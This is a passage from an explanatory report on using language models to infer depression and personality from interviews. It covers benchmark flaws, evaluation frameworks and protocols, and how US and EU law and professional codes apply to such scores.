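Burdisso and colleagues list earlier text-only results on DAIC-WOZ. Systems that used only the participants' words scored between 0.60 and 0.84, and those that also used Ellie's scored between 0.77 and 0.86. Some of that difference may come from the shortcut. There is no standard amount to subtract, so researchers have to rerun each system without the interviewer's words. Later work has begun to take the problem into account. *Psychologically-Grounded Graph Modeling for Interpretable Depression Detection* (2026) acknowledges that the interviewer's prompts can inflate results, and *Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics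 Improve Depression Detection in Dyads?* (2026) treats DAIC-WOZ as a controlled benchmark, not as evidence that a system is ready for clinics.

In the table above, the graph network's score fell from 0.85 on the development set to 0.59 on the test set with the participants' words, and from 0.88 to 0.62 with Ellie's. The researchers had tried several settings and kept whichever did best on the development interviews, which inflates the development scores. Both drops were 26 points, far more than the 3 points gained by using Ellie's words instead of the participants'.

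Ishikawa and Duke (2026), in *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks*, show how unstable such rankings are. Of the 96 set-ups they tried on E-DAIC, the one that ranked first in cross-validation, where each interview takes a turn as test data, ranked 20th on the official test set of 56 people. The set-up that ranked first on the official test set was 41st in cross-validation. This matters for the whole field because, in a review they cite, 73 of 131 published performance estimates came from DAIC-WOZ or collections derived from it.

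They also took systems that had scored almost perfectly on one collection and tested them on others. A Chinese text model fell from an F1 of about 0.95 to a macro-F1 of 0.27 on another Chinese collection. Part of the drop came from a badly placed threshold, since the model's AUC there was still 0.67. But a clinic that bought the system because of its 0.95 score would have found that it performed far worse than expected.

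In a further test, Ishikawa and Duke compared different parts of the same person's interview. A text model's estimated probability of depression was 0.42 higher for parts with a lot of talk about symptoms than for parts with little. A model that analyzed the voice gave almost the same estimate for both. Talk about symptoms is relevant evidence, so using it was not necessarily a mistake. But the text model's score depends heavily on which topics the interviewer brings up, so clinics that ask different questions can't assume their scores are comparable.

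### ELLIPS

These problems start with choices that researchers make before they calculate any results. *Introducing ELLIPS* (Rocca, Pistilli and colleagues, 2024) lists ethical questions about those choices, written specifically for research that infers psychiatric conditions from language.

ELLIPS is based on seven principles. Autonomy, beneficence and justice come from the Belmont Report, and the other four come from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Responsible scientific inference means weighing the consequences of a wrong conclusion. Credit allocation means drawing properly on existing knowledge, in this case from psychiatry as well as computer science. Transparency means letting others check the work, and social responsibility means considering the work's effects on society.

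Rocca and colleagues apply the principles to six stages of decision:

| Stage | Sample question, in shortened form |
|---|---|
| Target variables | Would predicting this support a clinician's judgement or replace it? |
| Training data | Do the data include the accents, dialects and multilingual speakers found among patients? |
| Model architecture | Can the model give explanations that clinicians and patients understand? |
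| Evaluation protocols | In which situations are the predictions likely to be unreliable? |
| Model and data availability | How can others check the model without making misuse easy? |
| Mode of deployment | How will clinicians learn how likely and how costly errors are? |

The question about target variables is probably the most useful, because the usual choice makes the task unrealistically easy. In most studies, models separate people with one clear diagnosis from people with no psychiatric condition. Rocca and colleagues cite a study in which such models reached F1 scores of up to 0.9, but no higher than 0.5 when distinguishing several diagnoses from one another. Clinicians face the harder task, since few people come to them with no symptoms.

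Rocca and colleagues illustrate the method with autism. Most researchers who study language in autism try to distinguish autistic people from people without any neurodevelopmental condition, because they think earlier diagnosis is needed. Rocca and colleagues reply that there is no good evidence that earlier diagnosis helps. A clinician also has to consider ADHD, a language delay or social anxiety, and a person may have more than one of these. Estimating anxiety or inattention from speech could therefore be more helpful than a yes-or-no answer about autism. A tool that outputs "autistic" would also be easier to misuse for screening job applicants.

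They point out that white middle-class boys and men are the easiest autistic people to recruit, and that studies tend to prefer people who speak only one language. A model trained on data from such studies may work badly for women and bilingual speakers. They recommend asking clinicians and autistic communities how different mistakes would harm different groups, then reporting errors accordingly.

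The case shows how the questions could change a project at the planning stage, when changes are easy to make. But it is a thought experiment, and nobody built the improved tool to see whether it helped anyone.

As with most checklists, a team can also answer every question in ELLIPS and still release a poor product. ELLIPS sets no minimum accuracy. None of its questions is directly about whether the model works from the interviewer's words alone, although a team might check this if it answers the question about unreliable predictions carefully.

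There is little sign so far that later work has adopted it. The March 2026 interviewer study doesn't cite it, though it concerns exactly this kind of research, and it isn't among the seven frameworks that Golden and Aboujaoude compare.

### Reporting guidelines and readiness frameworks

Medicine has checklists with the narrower aim of making researchers report what they did. According to *Extension of the Consolidated Criteria for Reporting Qualitative Research Guideline*, TRIPOD-LLM covers studies that develop or evaluate language models, CONSORT-AI covers randomised trials involving AI, and SPIRIT-AI covers the plans for such trials. Guidelines for older kinds of AI don't fit language models well. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, which is about radiology, explains that a language model can give different answers to identical input.

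Some researchers use TRIPOD-LLM. *The Performance of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 in Complex Medical Scenarios*, for example, includes a completed checklist. But when reviewers applied the checklist to 23 studies for *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology*, they found that many left out details of the prompts and few dealt with fairness. Given Lin's results, leaving out the prompt is a serious omission. Complete reporting lets readers find out whether a tool is bad, though it doesn't make the tool any better.

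READI, a readiness framework for behavioural health, is used to evaluate products instead of papers. Stade and colleagues ask whether an application is safe, private, fair, effective, suitably engaging and practical to use. In their example, a chatbot for depression detects suicidal users and protects users' data but is still not ready, because nobody has shown that it works better than no treatment. They also want developers to repeat the evaluation after release.

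Golden and Aboujaoude note that READI doesn't produce scores, which makes it hard to compare products. Their own framework, FAITA-MH, produces scores, but they say nobody has formally validated its scoring. They found that none of the seven frameworks reported involving people with experience of mental illness in setting the criteria. *A Prompt Engineering Framework for Large Language Model–Based Mental Health Chatbots* uses both READI and FAITA-MH to plan how to validate its design.

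ELLIPS is most useful before a project starts, TRIPOD-LLM when researchers write up their results, and READI when a clinic decides whether to adopt a product, but none of them replaces the measurements themselves.

### A protocol

Suppose a clinic wants a model to read intake interviews and choose which new patients a nurse should phone within a week. A reasonable evaluation would go through ten steps in this order.

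1. **State the purpose.** "Find patients with untreated depression for a phone call" is specific enough to test, while "support mental health" is not. The purpose also determines which mistakes matter most.

2. **Set out the theory.** The team writes down what it means by depression and what the score should and shouldn't correlate with. It also decides whether past treatment counts as evidence.

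3. **Use data like those of actual use.** The interviews should come from the clinic's own kind of patients, including those with several conditions, and use its real questions and transcription software. No patient should appear in both the training and the test data. *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings* finds the evidence for diagnosis and risk assessment much less convincing than that for documentation, and calls for studies that follow real patients forward in time instead of relying on written cases and old records.

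4. **Fix the version.** This includes the model, prompt, answer format, scoring rule and transcription program. Lin recommends treating a change to any of them as a new instrument.

5. **Register the measures and pass marks in advance.** Otherwise the team can try 96 set-ups and report the winner. The measures should include agreement between reworded prompts, separation from anxiety and distress, and a version that reads only the interviewer. *An Acceptance Criteria Framework for Determining the Implementation Fit* describes how to set minimum standards beforehand and keep a record of the decision.

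6. **Report results for subgroups, with their uncertainty.** If 15% of 600 patients are depressed, the test includes 90 depressed people, and a sensitivity of 80% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. A minority group of 100 patients would include only about 15 depressed people, and its margin would be about 20 points. The clinic may need to recruit more people from small groups before it can say anything about them.

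7. **Compare the model with humans and with a questionnaire.** The human comparison should include clinicians who can talk to the patient, not just people reading transcripts. The questionnaire is easy to forget. In Lin's study, 40 completed questionnaires gave almost as precise an estimate of how common depression was as the same questionnaires combined with the model's ratings. If a two-minute form does the job as well, the clinic doesn't need to analyse anyone's interview.

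8. **Publish the prompts**, along with the scoring rule and the set-ups that failed.

9. **Get an outside team to repeat the test** in another clinic, without adjusting the model to the new data first. It can then recalibrate the threshold with local patients and report both results.

10. **Monitor the tool after release.** The clinic can rerun a fixed set of interviews every month to see whether the scores have drifted, and keep a record of missed cases and other harm. It should decide beforehand what would make it stop using the tool. Golden and Aboujaoude add that companies often update closed models without notice, so any approval should name a version and a date.

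A research project on group averages could reasonably skip some of this. The full protocol would be expensive, perhaps too expensive for a small clinic, so several clinics have good reason to share one evaluation. Each would still have to check the threshold on its own patients.

### Objections

**The theory is disputed.** Psychiatrists don't agree on what depression is. Two people with the same diagnosis can have quite different symptoms, and Rocca and colleagues emphasise how much the symptoms of different diagnoses overlap. If a score doesn't correlate as the theory predicts, the theory may be wrong rather than the score, as Cronbach and Meehl recognised.

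A developer who doubts that depression is a single condition has reason to claim less, but can still test the assessment by estimating insomnia, guilt and loss of interest separately and validating each estimate. Registering the predictions in advance also makes it harder for the developer to blame the theory only after the product has failed.

**Predictive success is enough for some narrow purposes.** Doctors have used treatments that worked before anyone understood why, and a clinic might not care what a score measures if it reliably identifies people who will need help. A clinic that wants to know who will miss an appointment can check the predictions against attendance records. It needs no theory of motivation as long as it calls the result a risk of missing appointments.

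The argument is weaker for a "depression score", because the label is only a stand-in for the condition. A model that relies on Ellie's follow-up questions predicts the label well until somebody changes the questions. Knowing what a score measures helps a clinic anticipate such failures and gives the patient something specific to dispute. *Beyond rating scales* (2024) argues that language models are poised to move assessment away from questionnaires, but it makes this shift conditional on thorough validation for each intended use.

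Vendors can't disclose everything. A vendor may want to protect its prompts from competitors, and patients or applicants who knew the prompts might learn to manipulate the score. The vendor also can't publish the interviews, for the privacy reasons discussed earlier. And if it rents its model from another firm, it may not know how that firm trained the model.

Publishers of psychological tests have long kept many test questions confidential while publishing manuals with evidence of reliability and validity. A vendor could likewise give its prompts to an independent evaluator under a confidentiality agreement and publish the error rates, the subgroup results and the exact version tested. Buyers would have to trust the evaluator, which is less satisfactory than open publication but much better than trusting the vendor. A company that can't tell a clinic when the underlying model changes shouldn't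 sell it a score for decisions about individual patients, because the clinic wouldn't know whether an earlier evaluation still applies.

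## What do the law and professional rules require?

Rules on therapy, medical privacy, automated decisions, hiring and medical devices each cover part of psychological assessment by language models, and no single law governs all of it. These rules mostly depend on who uses a score and for what purpose, not on how accurate the score is, so a clinic or employer can evaluate a model carefully and still break the law by using it.

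### Consent and clinical use in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* took effect on August 1, 2025. It defines therapy services as services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental or behavioral health, so it covers assessment as well as treatment. Only licensed professionals may offer these services to the public. A company that sold people in Illinois a diagnosis from a chatbot would break the law even if it never treated anyone.

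If a therapist records or transcribes a session and wants AI to help with the notes, the therapist must first tell the client in writing that AI will be used and for what specific purpose. The client must then agree in writing, and can withdraw that consent later. Neither accepting broad terms of use that mention AI among unrelated matters nor closing a pop-up counts as consent. The therapist does not have to say where the recording goes, who can open it or how often the tool is wrong. Patients in the New York survey considered the first two important.

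The Act also bars a licensed professional from letting AI make independent therapeutic decisions, hold therapeutic conversations with clients, produce treatment plans or recommendations without the professional's approval, or "detect emotions or mental states".

Only the rule on plans and recommendations makes an exception for outputs that a professional has approved. Read literally, the Act therefore forbids psychologists from running a depression model on a client's transcript, even if the client agrees and the psychologist checks the result. A lawyer could argue that a symptom score is not a "mental state", since the Act doesn't define the term, but depression is hard to classify as anything else. Another clause lets professionals use AI to analyze "anonymized data" to track a client's progress, but it is unclear how they could do this with data that can no longer be linked to that client.

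Physicians are not "licensed professionals" under the Act, so the list as worded does not apply to psychiatrists. The state can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

### Other state laws

Ruder (2026), in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Illinois and Nevada. The states' laws differ in how far they apply beyond chatbots.

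Nevada's law, in force since July 2025, forbids companies from offering an AI system that does what would count as professional mental health care if a human did it. That should include diagnosis. Therapists there may use AI for administrative work but must check what it produces. Tennessee's law is much narrower. It bans presenting an AI system as a qualified mental health professional, so it restricts how companies advertise an assessment tool but not how a clinic uses one.

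For any of the seven, the definition of therapy matters more than the word "chatbot". A law that defines therapy to include diagnosis, as Illinois's does, can cover a program that only reads the transcript and never talks to the patient.

### What California vetoed and what it signed

California's legislature passed a similar bill, SB 903, by 40 votes to 0 in the Senate and 74 to 1 in the Assembly, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 30, 2026.

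The final text, which the bill tracker GovBuddy reproduces in *SB 903* (2026), was more permissive than the Illinois law in one important way. It would have allowed AI to detect mental states, screen people and produce assessment results or diagnoses, as long as a licensed professional reviewed and approved the output. AI could have scored a standard questionnaire without that approval and sent the result to a professional, but it could not have used the score to judge the person's condition or how urgently they needed care.

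SB 903 was stricter in other ways. It would have covered psychiatrists and required consent for recording screening interviews as well as therapy sessions. Patients who refused would have kept all their rights to care. Employers that required clinicians to use a tool would have been responsible for deploying it lawfully.

Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), a commentary by Azra Bihorac, reports that Newsom found the restrictions too broad, including the requirement that a professional approve routine screening results. Newsom invited further work on protecting professional judgment. The same day, he vetoed AB 2575, which would have protected clinicians from retaliation if they overrode a decision-support tool. He objected that the bill would have left the Labor Commissioner to decide questions about clinical standards.

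Newsom did sign AB 1979. According to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), clinics and hospitals must take "reasonable steps" to ensure that clinicians can exercise independent judgement when a decision-support system informs care. This covers a depression score that helps a clinician decide on a diagnosis or on whom to see first. Clinics also may not let AI independently perform any clinical function that legally requires a licence, so a model can suggest a diagnosis but not make one. The law leaves open whether sorting patients for a first appointment always requires a licence, a question SB 903 would have answered.

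### Is an inferred condition health data?

Ruth's employer would find little support in European law for arguing that a depression score is only a guess and not information about her health. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines health data as personal data that reveal something about a person's physical or mental health. Article 9 forbids anyone to process such data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent, health care by someone bound to secrecy, or research with safeguards.

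The Court of Justice of the European Union has read this broadly in three cases. In 2022 it held that publishing the name of an official's partner could reveal the official's sexual orientation, so data can be sensitive because of what others can infer from them. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), it held that the ban applies whether or not the information revealed is correct. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), about a pharmacist who sold medicines through Amazon, it treated customers' orders as health data even though there was only a certain degree of probability that the medicines were for the customers themselves.

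These rulings closely fit a model's output. A depression score is a probability about a named person, and under *Meta* it remains health data even if Ruth turns out not to be depressed. The philosophers' dispute over whether a false inference can invade privacy therefore matters less in European law. The score is also personal data that Ruth can ask to see.

It is harder to say whether the transcript was health data before anyone analysed it. If any text that could reveal an illness counted as health data, almost every long conversation would qualify. The Court has not said how likely an inference must be, but an employer who runs a transcript through a model that screens for depression can hardly deny that the result is about health.

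A personality score is a less clear case. Neuroticism is a tendency to feel anxious, low or irritable, and people who score high on it are more likely to have depression. A company could say that its neuroticism score measures an ordinary trait. This is plausible if the model only predicts scores on a Big Five questionnaire, but not if the company advertises the score as a sign of burnout or mental illness.

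### The gaps in American health privacy

HIPAA, the US health privacy law, covers health plans, most health care providers and the companies that handle data for them. It gives extra protection to psychotherapy notes, the notes a mental health professional makes on what was said in a counselling session and keeps apart from the rest of the medical record. In most cases a provider needs the patient's specific authorization to disclose these notes.

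This protection often won't cover a model's output. The definition excludes test results and any summary of diagnosis, symptoms or progress, which is what an assessment tool usually produces. The notes must also be kept separate from the ordinary record, so a summary that a program files there doesn't qualify. The ordinary HIPAA rules still apply, but they let a clinic use and share information for treatment, payment and its own operations without asking the patient each time. The therapist's private notes about Ruth can therefore have better protection than a severity score drawn from the same conversation.

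HIPAA generally doesn't apply to an employer who analyses a job interview, because the employer is not acting as a health care provider or plan. The law also excludes employment records, even when the employer is a hospital, and it doesn't cover many wellness apps. The Federal Trade Commission can act against apps that deceive their users, as it did in 2023 when the therapy company BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million over claims that it had shared users' health information with advertisers. But that case was based on broken promises, so an app that discloses such sharing in its terms is harder to challenge.

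California closes part of this gap. Its medical confidentiality law already covered mental health apps and their information about a user's "inferred or diagnosed" disorder. AB 1979 extends the law to health care chatbots and to what they infer about a user's mental health. The extension applies to chatbots that companies market as supporting health services, so it may not cover a general chatbot that people confide in.

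### When a score becomes a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the person explicitly consents, the decision is needed for a contract, or a law authorises it. Under the consent and contract exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. The exceptions are narrower if the decision uses health data.

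An organisation cannot always avoid Article 22 by having one company calculate a score and another make the decision. In *SCHUFA* (2023), a German credit agency gave a bank a score predicting whether a woman would repay a loan, and the bank refused her. The agency, SCHUFA, argued that only the bank had made a decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise nobody would have been properly answerable to her, since the bank made the decision but could not explain the score.

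A vendor that sells interview scores to employers is in much the same position. If recruiters nearly always reject people below a certain score, the vendor may be making automated decisions even though a recruiter signs each rejection. If recruiters consider the score alongside other things and often depart from it, Article 22 probably doesn't apply. A log of when recruiters disagreed with the score would help to show how much they rely on it.

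In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court added that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how such a decision used their data. An operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month phone contract because of an automated credit check. A complicated formula would not be enough, and a company that claims trade secrecy may have to show the details to a court or regulator, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation. Vendors of language models will find it difficult to provide such an explanation, because the reasons a model writes don't reliably show how it reached its answer.

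California's rule for employment is narrower. Under SB 947, which Newsom signed on the same day, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer that relies primarily on such a system must have a human reviewer corroborate the decision, for example with personnel files or witness interviews. The reviewer can't simply agree with the score. If the reviewer can't corroborate the decision, the employer may not use the output. The law takes effect on July 1, 2027, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation.

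### Emotion recognition and the EU AI Act

Since February 2, 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the ban covers job applicants as well as employees. The guidelines also define the medical exception narrowly, so employers can't use it to justify systems that detect burnout or depression among staff.

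The ban may not cover a model that reads only a transcript. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that works from biometric data, such as a person's face, voice or way of typing. The article containing the ban doesn't repeat this condition, but the Commission's guidelines apply it and treat analysis of written text as outside the ban. An employer could therefore argue that it may use software to look for anxiety in a transcript of what Ruth said, even though it may not use software that detects anxiety from her voice.

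This distinction is hard to justify by the harm to Ruth, since an employer who learns that she is anxious can reject her either way. The guidelines don't bind the courts, which could still apply the ban as it is worded. The narrower reading can be defended, though, because the Act's drafters were worried about unreliable claims to read feelings from faces and voices, and a ban on inferring emotions from text could also cover a program that sorts angry emails.

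A system outside the ban may still be "high-risk". The Act puts software for evaluating job candidates in this category, along with some systems for insurance, asylum and emergency triage. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, interpret the output, disregard it and stop the system. An employer that uses one must choose people with the training and authority to do this. (Whether such people catch many errors is a separate matter, as the evidence on human review suggests.)

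These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them. They now apply from December 2, 2027 for hiring and the other listed uses, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already need a safety assessment, such as many medical devices. Lawmakers did not postpone the ban on emotion recognition or any part of the GDPR.

### Is the model's inference a medical examination?

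The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) bars employers with at least 15 employees from giving applicants a medical examination, or asking whether they have a disability, before offering them a job. After making an offer, an employer may require an examination if it requires one of everyone entering the same kind of job, and it must keep the results confidential.

A personality test can count as a medical examination. In *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center* (2005), three brothers who worked for a rental company in Illinois had sought promotion to management. The company gave candidates a set of tests that included 502 questions from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), which psychologists use partly to diagnose mental illness. The company would not consider promoting anyone with more than 12 "deviations" across the tests, and all three brothers exceeded that number.

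The company argued that it had used the MMPI only to measure personality. It scored the answers by a method meant for employment, and no psychologist interpreted them. The federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit rejected this defence because the test was designed at least partly to reveal mental illness, and using it was likely to keep people with mental disorders out of management, whatever the company intended.

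On this reasoning, a depression score taken from a job interview should also count as a medical examination. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the ADA, defines one as a procedure or test that seeks information about a person's physical or mental impairments or health. Scoring an interview with a model trained to predict depression diagnoses fits this definition, and under *Karraker* it probably doesn't matter that no clinician is involved.

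The law was written for tests and questions, and courts have yet to settle how it applies to an inference from ordinary conversation. An employer could argue that it gave Ruth no test. She talked about her work and a program later read the transcript, whereas the brothers had to answer hundreds of questions, some plainly about symptoms. This argument is weak, because a doctor who tests a blood sample a week after drawing it is still examining the patient.

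A Big Five score is easier to defend. The EEOC distinguishes tests for mental disorders from tests of traits such as honesty and habits. In its 2022 guidance on AI in hiring, which it removed from its website in January 2025, the EEOC said that asking whether an applicant's friends would call them "generally optimistic" was not a question about disability, even though the answer might be related to some diagnoses. It added that an employer could still break the law if the test screened out someone with depression who could do the job, unless the employer showed that the test was job-related and necessary for the business.

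### Medical devices and professional codes

American law treats software intended to diagnose disease as a medical device. Some tools that advise professionals are exempt, but only if the professional can independently review the basis for the advice. A language model that produces a depression score may not meet this condition, because the professional can't rely on the model's written reasons. Software that gives the score directly to patients doesn't qualify for the exemption.

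When advisers to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) met in November 2025 to discuss generative AI for mental health, the agency had not authorized any such device. In 2026 it published a discussion paper on regulating generative AI in medical devices and invited comments until October 19. In that paper, the FDA notes that a conversational device may start by informing a patient and end by directing them, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who sets the rules of engagement for AI agents?* (2026). An assessment program could drift in a similar way if it begins by asking about sleep and ends by telling the user that they are depressed. But a discussion paper creates no duties, and a company that sells personality scores to employers without any medical claim probably isn't selling a medical device.

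The ethics code of the American Psychological Association (APA) contains rules that predate language models but apply to them fairly easily. Psychologists should give opinions about someone's psychological characteristics only after an examination adequate to support those opinions. A psychologist who signs a model's report on a transcript from someone she has never met would have trouble meeting this rule. Psychologists should also use instruments whose validity and reliability have been established for the kind of person they are assessing, or explain the limits of the results. They remain responsible for interpreting a test even if an automated service scores it.

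The code requires informed consent for assessment except when the law requires the test, when the test is of whether someone is able to make decisions, or when consent is implied because testing is routine. Its example of routine testing is people voluntarily agreeing to assessment when they apply for a job. Implied consent is a much weaker standard than the moral conditions discussed earlier, and it is better suited to a questionnaire that applicants can see than to an analysis they don't know about.

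In its 2025 guidance on AI for psychologists who provide health services, the APA recommends telling clients how AI is used, checking its output for errors and bias, and keeping the final judgement with the psychologist. The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, whose members study work and hiring, has advised since 2023 that AI-based hiring assessments should meet the same standards as other tests. These assessments should predict job performance, give consistent scores, treat groups fairly and be properly documented.

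A psychologist who breaks such a code can lose her licence, because licensing boards often enforce these codes. But the codes don't bind a software company or a recruiter who isn't a psychologist.

### Too broad or too narrow?

The technology industry objected to SB 903 mainly because it would slow access to care. TechNet, an industry group, said the bill put "a clinician bottleneck" in front of intake and screening tools when there are too few behavioral health workers. Supporters also pointed to the shortage. In *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, Senator Steve Padilla's office notes that nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few mental health providers, but treats this as a reason to protect people who turn to chatbots instead. The bill's sponsors included the California Psychological Association and the union that represents Kaiser's therapists.

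The industry has a good point about screening that leads only to an offer of help, since approving each offer takes time that a psychologist could spend with patients. The point is much less persuasive for a diagnosis or a decision to turn somebody away.

The California Hospital Association made a similar complaint about an earlier version of AB 1979. It wrote that the bill would prohibit AI in any activity involving professional judgement and disrupt tools already built into health records, such as predictive alerts and summaries. The final law is narrower, since it forbids AI only from performing licensed functions independently and exempts documentation that requires no professional judgement.

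Employers also thought SB 947 was too vague. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), the business group CalChamber complained of "overly broad definitions". On psychological assessment, though, the signed law is narrow. According to a California Senate analysis, an earlier version defined "predictive behavior analysis" to include inferring a worker's personality or emotional state. The signed text has no such provision. It does forbid employers to infer an employee's protected status, which under California law includes mental disability, but this rule does not mention applicants. An employer could therefore reject an applicant because of a depression score without breaking it.

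Together, the rules are strictest for the people with the most training. In Illinois, a psychologist apparently may not use a model to look for depression in a client's transcript, even if the client wants her to, but an employer with no training in psychology faces no comparable ban on using one to score an applicant's personality.

### One interview in Chicago and Lyon

Suppose Ruth records a video interview for an office job. A vendor's model scores her neuroticism from the transcript, and the recruiter rejects everyone in the top fifth without further review.

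| | Chicago | Lyon |
|---|---|---|
| What must the employer tell Ruth beforehand? | That AI may analyse the video, how it works and what kinds of characteristics it considers | What method the employer uses, for what purpose and on what legal basis |
| Does the employer need her consent? | Yes | Consent is a poor basis, because she can't freely refuse |
| Must the score be relevant to the job? | Yes, if it tends to screen out people with a disability | Yes, in every case |
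| Can the score alone decide? | Generally yes | Generally no |
| Can she have the recording deleted? | Yes, within 30 days of asking | Yes, once the employer has no lawful reason to keep it |

In Chicago, the state's therapy law doesn't apply, because Ruth's job interview isn't meant to diagnose or treat her. HIPAA doesn't apply either. The main rule is the Illinois Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act, in force since 2020, which requires the notice and consent in the table. The employer may not use AI to evaluate applicants who refuse, but the Act doesn't require it to offer them another kind of interview. Since January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has also required employers to give notice when they use AI in hiring, and it forbids uses that have a discriminatory effect.

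Ruth's best argument would come from the ADA. Illinois is in the Seventh Circuit, so *Karraker* binds the federal courts there. If the vendor built its neuroticism score from an ordinary Big Five questionnaire, the employer could probably persuade a court that the assessment is not a medical examination. Ruth would have a strong case if the vendor trained the model on psychiatric diagnoses or promised to identify applicants at risk of depression. She would first have to find out how the vendor built and marketed the score, and the explanation she received before the interview might not include that.

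Even if the score is not a medical examination, Ruth could argue that it screens out people with depression. The employer would then need evidence that neuroticism matters for the job and that the model measures it. Showing that the model measures it would be difficult. Arumugam and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.15 between a model's neuroticism scores and questionnaire scores, even with long life stories. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, only about 26% of the applicants whom the model puts in the top fifth would also be in the top fifth on the questionnaire, compared with 20% if applicants were picked at random.

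The employer would face legal problems sooner in Lyon. The GDPR already requires personal data to be accurate, relevant and limited to what is necessary, and a score this weak is hard to defend on any of those grounds. French employment law also requires the information an employer requests from applicants to have a direct and necessary link to the job. The AI Act's ban on emotion recognition probably doesn't apply, because the model reads only text and neuroticism is a lasting trait, not an emotion. The Act's duties for high-risk hiring systems don't start until December 2027.

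The recruiter's method would also break Article 22, unless one of the article's exceptions applied. Under *SCHUFA*, Article 22 would cover the vendor even though the recruiter sends the rejections. The exception for contractual necessity probably wouldn't apply, since companies hired office workers for a long time without such scores. Ruth could demand an explanation, ask a human to reconsider and complain to the French data protection authority without proving that she has a disability or that the employer thought she did.

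If the employer in Lyon changed the tool so that it also judged how nervous Ruth sounded, the AI Act's ban would apply immediately. In Chicago, the same change might trigger the state's biometric privacy law, but only if the software made a voiceprint that could identify her. Even then, the employer could use the tool with her written consent.
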